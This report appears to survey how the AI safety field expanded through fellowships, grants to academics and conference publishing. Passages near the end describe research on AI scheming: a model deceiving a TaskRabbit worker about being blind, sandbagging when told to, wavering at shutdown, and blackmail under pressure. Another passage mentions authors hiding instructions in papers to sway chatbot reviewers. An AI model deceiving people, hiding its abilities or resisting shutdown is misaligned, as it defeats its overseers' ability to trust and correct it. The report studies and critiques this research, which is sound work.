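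Govern for America (GFA) offers a clearer contrast because agencies pay its fellows' salaries, which range from $45,000 to $75,000 a year. GFA's *How to Apply* describes a two-year program for recent graduates that does not select people by nomination or recommendation. An agency that pays a fellow has to give up something else, so its request is good evidence that it wants the help, whereas a senator who takes a Horizon fellow gets an expert for free. But GFA's pay would attract few experienced AI engineers, and its fellows generally hold entry-level jobs.

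The federal government has also started to recruit technologists directly. Horizon's mid-2026 newsletter *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes Tech Force, a program launched in 2025 that places technologists in federal agencies for limited terms. The White House has ordered more cybersecurity hiring through Tech Force and a reserve of vetted AI experts whom agencies can call on. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that government needed this expertise on its permanent staff. In the meantime, Horizon is offering an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices as soon as possible.

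### Expert advocates or a popular movement

Policy professionals and fellows are most useful if a few well-placed experts can get good laws passed. Transformer's late 2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with several successes, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law.

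In an April 2026 essay, Transformer proposes broadening the base through a coalition with people worried about jobs, children, surveillance and data centers. McCoy, who then led Humans First's work with the left, said the people AI affects most will fight hardest. A March protest in San Francisco against the race to superintelligence drew a couple of hundred people at most. Existential risk also came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll, so the essay suggests that existential risk may need other causes to get onto the agenda at all.

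Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), thinks such a coalition would stop focusing on existential risk. He argues that useful AI policies change as the technology does, but movements struggle to drop the demands that brought their members together. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths. Supporters of AI safety would have no shared way to judge whether a change of plan is working, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. The coalition would then turn to more popular causes, such as hostility to big technology companies.

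He fears that a movement could ruin existing public support, partly because of a 2025 vote in which 99 senators removed a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks they did so partly because the public opposition looked genuine, and that politicians could have dismissed it if funders had organized it. He also doesn't expect moderate groups to benefit from having radical ones beside them, since that works only when the public can tell them apart, and these groups may share donors. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that radical groups can help or hurt moderate ones. Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular, but her organization's researchers credit them with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping more moderate groups win policy changes.

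The April essay implies that safety groups should hire union organizers, parents' advocates and popular video makers, and give them some say over the message. Leicht's argument supports hiring researchers and negotiators who can revise a proposal when the technology changes. He also wants small groups that speak for one constituency, such as Encode, which combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Both sides could therefore employ a union organizer, but they disagree about whether the organizer should recruit workers to an AI safety movement or represent them on an issue of their own.

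Events in 2026 support parts of both arguments. The cross-party version of Humans First lasted about a month, as Leicht would expect of such a mixed coalition. Its conservative successor was also accused, as he had predicted, of being a front for wealthy donors. Yet the successor did not drop extreme risks for easier causes, since it supports government approval of the most powerful models, which is close to the center of the safety agenda.

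In April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, a protest group that condemned the attack. Leicht had warned that a movement's worst moments would damage everyone in the field. The Transformer essay draws the opposite lesson, that angry people need a peaceful organization to join, but this case is weak evidence for that view because the suspect had already found one.

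The government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials, supports the case for experts who can adapt quickly. According to Horizon, the Treasury took a leading part in the response, though it had had little to do with AI policy six months earlier. A campaign built around another department would have had to start again. But the model itself was the main reason officials paid attention, so the episode provides little evidence about whether advocates of either kind could have got their attention.

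Insider advocacy has not protected the field's reputation either. In September 2026, the Defense Department's technology office posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," and other officials joined in. Nolan and Forlini report that 63% of Americans in a recent Politico poll nevertheless saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Also in September, a bipartisan group in the House urged its leaders to act "before true catastrophes occur," according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Because officials had attacked the founding network and its ideas, someone like Kremer is now more valuable to the field and a grant from Moskovitz is more of a liability.

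## Grant programs for academics new to AI safety

A research grant can bring a professor into AI safety without anyone moving, unlike a Horizon fellowship, which places fellows in government offices. Professors also already supervise researchers, and the field is short of supervisors.

The funder publishes a call for proposals listing the questions it will pay people to study. Eligibility rules often limit applicants to people employed by a university or a nonprofit. Reviewers judge the proposals by the standards they know, so a panel of roboticists and a panel of alignment researchers could pick different winners from the same proposals. Much of the money typically pays doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. They may matter more to the field than the professor leading the project, because a tenured professor can return to an old topic when the grant ends, while a student who has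 spent three years on AI safety has few papers on anything else to show an employer.

Three principal investigators at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, won a British government grant that supports five researchers full time for two years. They will study whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them.

### The first calls to academics

In January 2015, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. FLI offered about $6 million of it in a grant competition that, according to Open Philanthropy, was the first to explicitly fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Two larger programs followed in 2023. The National Science Foundation, the main US agency for basic research, launched *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. OpenAI announced *Superalignment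 Fast Grants* in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

| | FLI | NSF | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $7.2 million | $20 million planned | $10 million |
| Awards | 37, from nearly 300 applications | 18 planned, 11 in the first group | Not stated in the call |
| Who judged | AI experts and a review panel | NSF staff, usually with 3 to 10 outside experts per proposal | Not stated in the call |
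| Newcomers | Sought | Eligible, but not singled out | Explicitly sought |

FLI funded both newcomers and the founding network. The winners included a Carnegie Mellon project to make AI systems explain their decisions and a Stanford study of AI's economic effects, but also MIRI. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that her small AI research group had won $49,310. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favored neither newcomers nor the founding network, but it was involved in the selection process. Its adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped review the early applications, and its representatives attended the panel's final meeting. Open Philanthropy then added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

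The financial terms of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grants may have put off some of the outsiders FLI wanted. FLI's *AI grant results* (2015) reports that applicants requested about $100 million, about 14 times the amount available. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win, and it capped payments for a university's overheads at 15%. Some strong proposals from leading institutions then dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy never learned why, but suspected that the small budgets had contributed. It also thought this might partly explain why FLI funded so little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Grace's group could employ a part-time researcher for a year on its $49,310, but a well-funded laboratory had much less reason to apply.

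NSF gave private donors less say. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned budget, but it and Good Ventures could only observe the review and read its paperwork. NSF made the decisions, and employees of the two funders could not take part in any proposal. The donors did help set the program's purpose, which NSF described as building on the three organizations' joint goals.

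OpenAI made the most direct appeal to newcomers. It required no experience in alignment and promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Its topics included interpretability, ways for AI to help people check other AI systems, and "weak-to-strong generalization" (what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor). Graduate students could win $150,000 for a year, half of it for computing and research. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would control it. It also invited winners to a Slack group where they could meet its own researchers and others working on alignment.

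Those contacts depended on OpenAI's plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* cites a 2026 New Yorker report that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team. OpenAI's new safety fellowship is too short to redirect a university laboratory's research.

### The programs since 2025

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, issued a request for proposals in technical AI safety in 2025. According to the grants directory Granted AI, the call has no fixed deadline, and the expected spending is roughly $40 million, or substantially more if the applications are good enough. That would be a large increase from 2024, when Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that the foundation spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight.

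The foundation has not announced another call for proposals, but it seems to expect one. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship under Jake Mendel, one of the foundation's program officers, in which a fellow may draft part of a future call. The fellow would read the literature and consult many outside experts, with guidance from Mendel. Someone at the start of a career in AI safety could therefore help decide which research questions professors can get funding to study.

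Schmidt Sciences, the research nonprofit of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, focuses more directly on universities. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have weak commercial reasons to do basic science. Academics have the skills for that science but lack computing power and access to models. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects with average funding of about $370,000 each. The Center for AI Safety supplied computing power, and OpenAI provided access to its models.

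In a further call, on the risks of letting models do more computation before they answer, Schmidt Sciences' *AI Safety Science* offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months. One goal was to enlarge the academic safety community. The call led to 20 more projects.

For its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences raised the maximum grant to $5 million or more. Universities, national laboratories and nonprofit research groups anywhere in the world could apply by May 17 for one to three years of funding. Staff and outside reviewers judge the proposals, and their first listed criterion is fit with Schmidt's research agenda. They prefer collaborations between several laboratories. For grants above $1 million, they give priority to projects that are clearly a main focus of the lead researcher. That rule favors professors who have changed direction, or are ready to, over those who want to try a small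 project first. The smaller grants suit cautious professors better, but Schmidt says it is most interested in the large ones.

The British program had the widest reach. *The Alignment Project*, published by the UK government in July 2025, sought "researchers across many fields who may have never considered this topic before." Grants normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the program received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60.

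The first stage therefore mattered most to outsiders, and it was quick. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) set a deadline of September 10, with results due by September 18. The institute's "research sponsors" scored each short proposal for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity, and applicants had to pass all five.

Each shortlisted applicant then had three or four weeks of help from a sponsor, partly to explain more clearly how the research would reduce risk. This was a good design for newcomers, because BlueDot had nearly rejected strong participants for being vague about that. To keep the final decision fair, sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged the full proposals. But applicants got a sponsor's help only after passing the first stage, where an outsider's proposal could easily have failed without it.

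The institute invited everyone to apply, but when career changers with little research experience asked whether they could, it replied that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. It would pay for doctoral students' work on a project but not for a four-year doctorate, and it would not pay for training because it expected teams to have the skills already. An established economist could enter AI safety through these grants much more easily than a software engineer who wanted to become a researcher.

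The invitation reached some such people. Two of the winners, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are economists who study how rules and information affect behavior. They and their colleagues will apply this work to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or forget. The project has to go beyond what economists know about people, because a developer can build an AI system that forgets something, which an employer can't make an employee do.

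The UK AI Security Institute had promised another round of grants for the summer of 2026. The institute's *Alignment Project* now says that a similar program is unlikely this year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A gap like this matters to a professor who has just hired doctoral students, because the first grants last only 6 to 24 months, less time than a doctorate takes.

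### A count of newcomers

None of these announcements gives the number of grantees who were new to AI safety. A rough count is possible for an older program because its funder, Open Philanthropy, published the recipients' names. In late 2021, Open Philanthropy called for work on deep learning systems that could help with alignment. It lists 23 recipients, who shared $15.7 million. All but one worked at a university or a similar academic institute, and none worked for an AI safety organization.

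For this count, a recipient was already connected to the field if, before the call, they had co-written a paper about aligning AI with human goals or had received research funding from Open Philanthropy or FLI. Everyone else is a newcomer. At least five of the 23 were already connected:

| Recipient | Earlier connection |
|---|---|
| Ruth Fong, Princeton | Open Philanthropy AI fellowship, 2018 |
| Roger Grosse, Toronto | Open Philanthropy grant to his research group, 2020 |
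| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | Co-wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016 |
| David Krueger, Cambridge | Co-wrote *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*, 2018 |
| Michael Wellman, Michigan | FLI grant, 2015 |

Five of the 23 recipients (22%) had earlier connections to AI safety, which leaves at most 18 newcomers (78%). The count is based on well-known papers and grants rather than every recipient's full publication list, so a complete search could only lower the number of newcomers. If it found five more people with earlier connections, 13 of the 23 (57%) would still be new.

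The result also depends on what counts as an AI safety paper. David Bau of Northeastern University had spent years on interpretability before Open Philanthropy funded him to continue. He counts as a newcomer only because the rule requires a paper about alignment and doesn't count his earlier interpretability research. The rule also misses friendships, or a student who had spent years in an EA group. Still, a foundation at the center of the founding network gave most of these grants to people with no obvious earlier tie to that network. These grants are much better evidence of a change in the field's composition than a count of course graduates, because the recipients already ran research groups.

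It is harder to find out whether these academics stayed in AI safety. At least two of the 18 apparent newcomers later won another AI safety grant. Surya Ganguli of Stanford shares one from the Alignment Project, and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois joined Schmidt Sciences' program, according to the Siebel School's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. There may be others, because the later announcements name only a few winners. A second grant is also an imperfect sign of commitment, since it may show only that money was still available.

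The funders' program pages cite no study that followed grantees after their grants ended. In 2015 Open Philanthropy said it intended to write publicly about the FLI projects' progress, based on annual updates that grantees had to submit only while they were funded.

The UK institute could do better because, like MATS with its waiting list, it has a comparison group in the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down. The winners presumably had better proposals, but checking both groups' publication lists in a few years would take little more than an afternoon.

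### Relabeled research

A common objection to these grants is that professors relabel their existing research as AI safety without changing it. NSF seems to have anticipated this. It excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. It also required applicants to state what they meant by safety, under what conditions their system would be safe, and how they would test it.

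NSF announced its first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million, with a short summary of each. Two are mainly about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Most of the others concern robots, self-driving vehicles, power systems or methods for controlling such machines. Engineers had worked on problems like these long before most AI safety funding existed. To someone worried about a superhuman language model, NSF appears to have funded control engineers to continue their existing work.

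But NSF had asked for such projects in its call, which named healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous systems as areas where failures matter. On the simplest definition of AI safety, a project to stop a self-driving car from crashing belongs to the field. The awards are better evidence that NSF and the founding network meant different things by "safety" than that anyone misled a reviewer. Showing that researchers relabeled their work as safety research would require comparing what they published before and after their grants, and none of the funders' pages includes such a comparison.

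Some Alignment Project grants are harder to classify. Eva Silverstein and Ganguli are working with an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) that Silverstein helped develop. It follows a known probability distribution, so it should be easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. They will test whether this lets them steer training toward aligned models, which is a safety question. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which by itself is ordinary AI research. Which experiments they finish will show whether the grant redirected an existing method toward safety or paid for the method's development with safety as a hoped-for benefit.

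Relabeling can even help when it brings in a useful idea under an unfamiliar name. One Schmidt project is titled "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models". Social scientists use "Hawthorne effect" for people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is watching, which is close to what the ELLIS team calls test awareness. Researchers who know the older literature on the effect may know how earlier experimenters dealt with it.

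Schmidt's 2026 criteria should discourage the laziest attempts to relabel existing work as AI safety. Applicants who propose a new benchmark must argue that it measures what they say it does, and vague promises to "explore" a subject count against them. The rule about the lead researcher's main focus is less useful for preventing relabeling, since a professor could satisfy it by relabeling an entire laboratory.

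### Who writes the questions

The other objection is that academics may enter the field in large numbers and still answer questions that AI companies and EA-linked donors have chosen.

The Alignment Project is the best test of this, because a government runs it with some private funding. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, or 21%. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects won funding. The money could hardly have influenced the list of topics either, since OpenAI joined months after applications had closed, but Anthropic was a backer from the start.

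The UK AI Security Institute wrote the list of research questions in *Our priority research areas* and arranged it by discipline so that a mathematician or an economist could find something familiar. It gave more detail on areas that it and its collaborators had worked on, but said it would consider projects on other questions. For more ideas, it pointed applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A newcomer who followed this advice would have learned what the field needs from two AI companies and a nonprofit that already specialized in AI safety.

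The project's advisers are more independent of the founding network. The UK AI Security Institute lists seven; five are professors, and one, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood. But some of the professors are forming their own network. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon advises the Alignment Project, sits on OpenAI's board and, according to Schmidt Sciences, has a Schmidt grant. Yoshua Bengio is also an adviser, has had Schmidt funding, and founded LawZero, which won one of the 60 grants. The institute had rules on conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in that decision. Even so, an economist applying for the first time is competing with people who help set the program's direction.

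Schmidt's advisers have similar ties. The program's board, as Granted AI reproduces it, includes a member of OpenAI's technical staff and a senior program officer from Open Philanthropy. *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* also appeared on LessWrong, where the founding network would see it. Yet Schmidt's 2025 winners include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. That Schmidt funded a skeptic despite these ties is some evidence against the objection.

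Companies can shape the research questions even when the government funds the work. In 2026 NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created a program for work on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. NSF's *AI Forge* presents it as a way to bring government, universities and industry together for national security. Universities can join without an existing federal contract, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and choose among 15 "critical challenges." According to a DARPA notice, the challenges came out of a workshop with eight leading AI companies. There is a good case for asking the companies, because they know where their models fail, but they are unlikely to suggest research into whether they should build those models at all.

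Academics in these programs choose their own methods, and reviewers can reward an approach that nobody at a company had considered. Academics have less say over which problems count as AI safety. FLI's first competition was in some ways broader than its successors, and funded research on autonomous weapons and on how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* was similarly broad, with 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. The Alignment Project was narrower. Bergemann and Morris could win money to study how to control an AI system, but they would have needed a different funder to study its effect on wages.

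## Publishing at academic conferences

A professor who wins an AI safety grant will usually try to publish the results at a machine learning conference, because universities hire and promote people partly on such papers. Many researchers in the founding network had no such incentive and posted their results on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where the people they most wanted to reach could read them the same day.

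Leading computer science conferences publish peer-reviewed research, as journals do in most sciences. Authors submit a finished paper by a deadline, and several researchers, usually without knowing who wrote it, judge whether the work is new, sound and clearly explained. The authors can respond to criticism before a more senior researcher recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best-known general machine learning conferences, and ACL is the leading conference for language research. Forums, preprint servers and company blogs publish work without this review, so outside criticism comes from readers after publication.

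| | Who checks a result | Wait before others can read it | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed conference | Several reviewers from the wider field | Three months or more | Researchers in universities and companies |
| Preprint server | Moderators check that it looks like research, and readers judge the rest | Usually days | Anyone who follows the subject, often through social media |
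| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Readers, in public comments | Minutes | Mostly people in or near AI safety |
| Company blog | The company's own staff, who may also worry about its image | Up to the company | Journalists, customers, officials and researchers |

Many researchers publish through more than one route. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller released *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* as a preprint in December 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings the following July.

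### Why safety researchers did not submit papers

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had urged AI safety researchers outside academia to submit their work to machine learning conferences. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) condenses a few of these conversations into a single exchange. The researchers say they don't submit because everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to. Krueger calls this a "stylized recounting", so it doesn't show how common each reason was.

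The clearest example of insularity is the claim by some people in AI safety that they already knew everyone worth talking to. Krueger replied that strangers might have valuable expertise. He also suggested, cynically by his own account, that staying out of conferences builds a moat around a topic, because anyone who wants to work on it has to approach the people already there, and nobody more skilled comes along to make their work obsolete. He proposed that funders require clear, readable results.

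Some of Krueger's readers thought the barrier to outsiders was academic publishing rather than forum posting. Forum posts are free and often easier to read than papers, while many journals charge for access. Another reader pointed out that people who post an idea only on LessWrong risk losing credit for it to an academic. Krueger answered that he was describing the effect of their behavior and not accusing anyone of bad motives.

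The best defense of the forums came from a researcher who works on alignment and neuroscience. He estimated that for some projects, preparing a conference paper would halve the time left for technical progress, and that the loss would be greater if it influenced the choice of topic. He had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, but believed far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the time on papers. Some researchers with peer-reviewed papers had told him he might be the first person to read their work closely, apart from their collaborators and referees. Another commenter replied that he was unusually proactive and had a PhD, whereas a beginner with neither advantage has little besides papers to show a stranger.

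The same commenter's stronger argument for publishing was that it is a public good. The researcher does the work of writing the paper, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Researchers who consider only their own interests will therefore publish too little, even if they are neither lazy nor cliquish. The neuroscience researcher objected that academics have the opposite problem, since they need publications for their careers and may exaggerate results or split one finding into several papers.

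Others complain that review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world." Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time for writing.

Hobbhahn's complaint justifies releasing a result before it is reviewed, but not skipping submission, since authors can post a preprint on the day they submit. Writing the paper and answering the reviews still takes time, and those reviews may not be worth much. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win favorable reviews from chatbots. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said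 people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before a conference begins. So mainstream researchers rely on early release too, although they generally submit the paper as well.

### Interpretability and the work it overlooked

Interpretability research is the best-documented example of the drawbacks of publishing on forums. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that studied the insides of language models with little contact between them. Natural language processing researchers had been publishing such work since about 2016. They started a popular workshop in 2018, and ACL gave the subject its own track in 2020.

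Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models. This work departed from the field's dominant method, which highlighted the pixels that had most influenced a model's decision. In 2021, after moving to Anthropic, Olah's group turned to language models, which other people were already studying with similar goals and methods.

Many of the researchers who followed came from outside machine learning and hoped to reduce the risk of extinction. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums and blogs, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing because it might speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers did not know the alignment community existed.

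When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, language researchers complained that they were reinventing old methods. One example is activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

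Researchers who didn't know the older work could easily repeat its mistakes, as well as fail to credit it. Language researchers had long used probes, small models trained to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a larger model's internal activity. They found that many badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they developed better comparisons. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer methods have many of the same problems.

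Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the language researchers' side, and some of their evidence is irritated social media posts, but anyone can check the dates of the earlier papers. They also credit the newcomers with much of the field's popularity and energy, and say that some of the newcomers' discoveries excited language researchers. In this case, the people from AI safety were the outsiders, and they had entered a specialty without meeting the people who already worked there.

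The separation has since narrowed. Mechanistic interpretability researchers now submit to general machine learning conferences, and longstanding language researchers speak at their meetings. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, conceded in 2023 that the newcomers had made less effort to join specialized language venues. ACL's former restrictions on preprints were one deterrent.

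### What homophily measures

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how much safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to find those about AI safety or ethics. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords and 609 contained both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. The network's homophily, the share of links that joined authors from the same community, was 83.1%.

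A network of six invented researchers shows how the calculation works. Ana, Ben and Chen work on safety, while Dina, Eli and Femi work on ethics. Six pairs have written papers together: Ana and Ben, Ana and Chen, Ben and Chen, Dina and Eli, Eli and Femi, and Chen and Dina.

| Measure | Invented network | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| All links that stay within one community | 5 of 6, or 83.3% | 83.1% |
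| Safety researchers' links that stay within safety | 3 of 4, or 75.0% | 73.5% |
| Ethics researchers' links that stay within ethics | 2 of 3, or 66.7% | 68.2% |

The overall figure is higher than either community's own figure because the link between Chen and Dina lowers both communities' figures but is counted only once in the total. Six people can form 15 pairs, 6 of them within a community, so about 40% of random links would fall within a community. Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% is well above the 51% or so that random links would give in a large network with the proportions they found.

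Every chain of co-authors between the two invented communities runs through Chen and Dina. Roytburg and Miller looked for real authors in that position and found that the best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. This is weaker evidence of a divide than it appears, because the figure was still 52.9% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. A few prolific authors connect much of the network whatever they work on. The better evidence is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

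The 83.1% figure has a weakness too, because the method behind it builds in some homophily. Roytburg and Miller labeled authors by the papers they had written. About half the authors in the network had a mixed record, and the three percentages are consistent only if the calculation put each of them on one side or the other. Two people who write a safety paper together therefore both become more likely to count as safety researchers. Labels based on authors' training, or on papers they wrote before they met, would avoid this.

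The larger problem with using the study as evidence of insularity is that it does not distinguish the founding network from outsiders. It counts a professor who has no ties to EA and studies attacks on chatbots as a safety researcher, just as it would someone from MIRI. Homophily could therefore be 83.1% even if outsiders wrote every safety paper.

### Entry into mainstream conferences

In the second large count, by Silva and Oduro, safety papers were split between technical and ethics conferences in almost the same proportions as papers in general. Machine learning and language conferences published 97.1% of the 2,182 safety papers and 97.5% of all papers in the sample. The three ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers, but this is not evidence that safety researchers avoid ethics conferences, because safety accounted for 3.7% of the papers there and 3.1% of those elsewhere. Safety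 papers are now ordinary at technical conferences, where they were rare in 2020.

The methods in these papers differ much more from those in ethics papers. (A paper can use several, so the shares overlap.)

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

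Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed small human studies inside technical papers. That is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, since they treated ethics papers the same way. Some of the gap is reasonable, because interpretability alone accounts for 35% of the safety papers, and a researcher studying how a model stores a fact doesn't need to interview anyone. But testing whether a chatbot can manipulate its users does require studying people.

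Together, the two counts show that the field has opened much more to computer scientists than to sociologists. Safety papers now pass review at the main technical conferences, whose reviewers need not share the founding network's assumptions. But the papers are still seldom written with ethics researchers, and they seldom use the methods of social science.

The two teams defined the field differently. Roytburg and Miller counted work on robustness and explanation as safety, while Silva and Oduro mostly put it in a separate category. They also covered different conferences, so the totals of 2,874 and 2,182 cannot show whether the field grew or shrank. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would also include research on bias and privacy, in which case the 83.1% would describe a division within AI safety. They argue that boundaries matter because they influence what researchers read, whom they work with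 and whom politicians consult as experts.

### The work that conferences miss

Neither count measures how much safety research bypasses conferences, because both teams collected only conference papers. For example, safety researchers might publish 1,000 conference papers and 500 other studies on forums and company websites one year, then 1,500 conference papers and 3,000 other studies the next. A sample of conference papers would show 50% growth, even though the share of research that had passed review fell from two-thirds to one-third.

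Roytburg and Miller had sensible reasons to leave out preprints. Nobody has reviewed them, many later become conference papers, and a search for every relevant one would have no clear stopping point. To find out how much work bypasses review, someone could instead list everything a dozen safety organizations released in one year and check two years later how much had appeared at a conference. The same study could show whether members of the founding network had changed their publishing habits or other people had written the new conference papers.

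Some of the field's central work may appear elsewhere. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, 1.3% of the safety total, on scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and methods for controlling untrustworthy models. Fourteen of these were about scheming, which was getting a great deal of attention from journalists and officials.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues examined some of the best-known research on scheming. As far as they could tell, none of the primary studies they cited as evidence of scheming had yet passed formal peer review. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project, so they were hardly hostile to the field.

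Their paper compared this work with ape-language research. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers who had raised the animals themselves recorded impressive moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast, but he documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. After he published this, the research lost its funding.

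Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in studies of AI. In one famous story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In another study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but a model that follows instructions would also do this.

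Researchers sometimes tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down. If it wavers, they may report that it resists being turned off. The critics also suggested comparing this with a test in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. If the model wavered just as often, conflicting instructions would be a simpler explanation than a desire to survive.

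They attributed these weaknesses partly to the risk of groupthink, because a small, overlapping set of authors from a tight-knit community had written most of the papers. Mapping co-authorship of scheming papers, as Roytburg and Miller did for the wider field, would test this claim.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized studies welcomed the critique and agreed that a study of how often models misbehave needs proper controls. But he argued that stress tests don't need them, because if a developer claims that a model always follows its rules, a single violation proves the claim false. He was least sympathetic to the complaint about words such as "pretending". The critics had compared a model to an actor, since playing a villain reveals little about what the actor is like. He replied that users mostly interact with the character, so it makes sense to describe what the character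 believes and wants.

He is right about stress tests, as long as nobody treats their results as estimates of normal behavior. One good example is enough to show that a model can resort to blackmail under extreme pressure, but showing that models tend to do so requires a comparison with less contrived situations. A careful reviewer would ask authors which claim they are making. Open discussion can clarify this too, as his reply shows, but by then newspapers may already have reported the stronger claim.

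*Scheming in the wild* (2026) later accepted part of the criticism, saying that experiments had lacked hypotheses and realistic conditions, and had often shown what models could do when prompted rather than what they were inclined to do. It still concluded that the behavior is concerning and could become catastrophic as more capable models spread.

### A shared conference and a proposed code

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) created a conference for both communities. The first meeting was in Paris in February 2025, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Attendance was free but required an invitation, which people applied for by submitting a statement of interest or a proposed talk or poster. This kind of invitation is easier for an outsider to get than one that depends on knowing the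 hosts. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second meeting a year later, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

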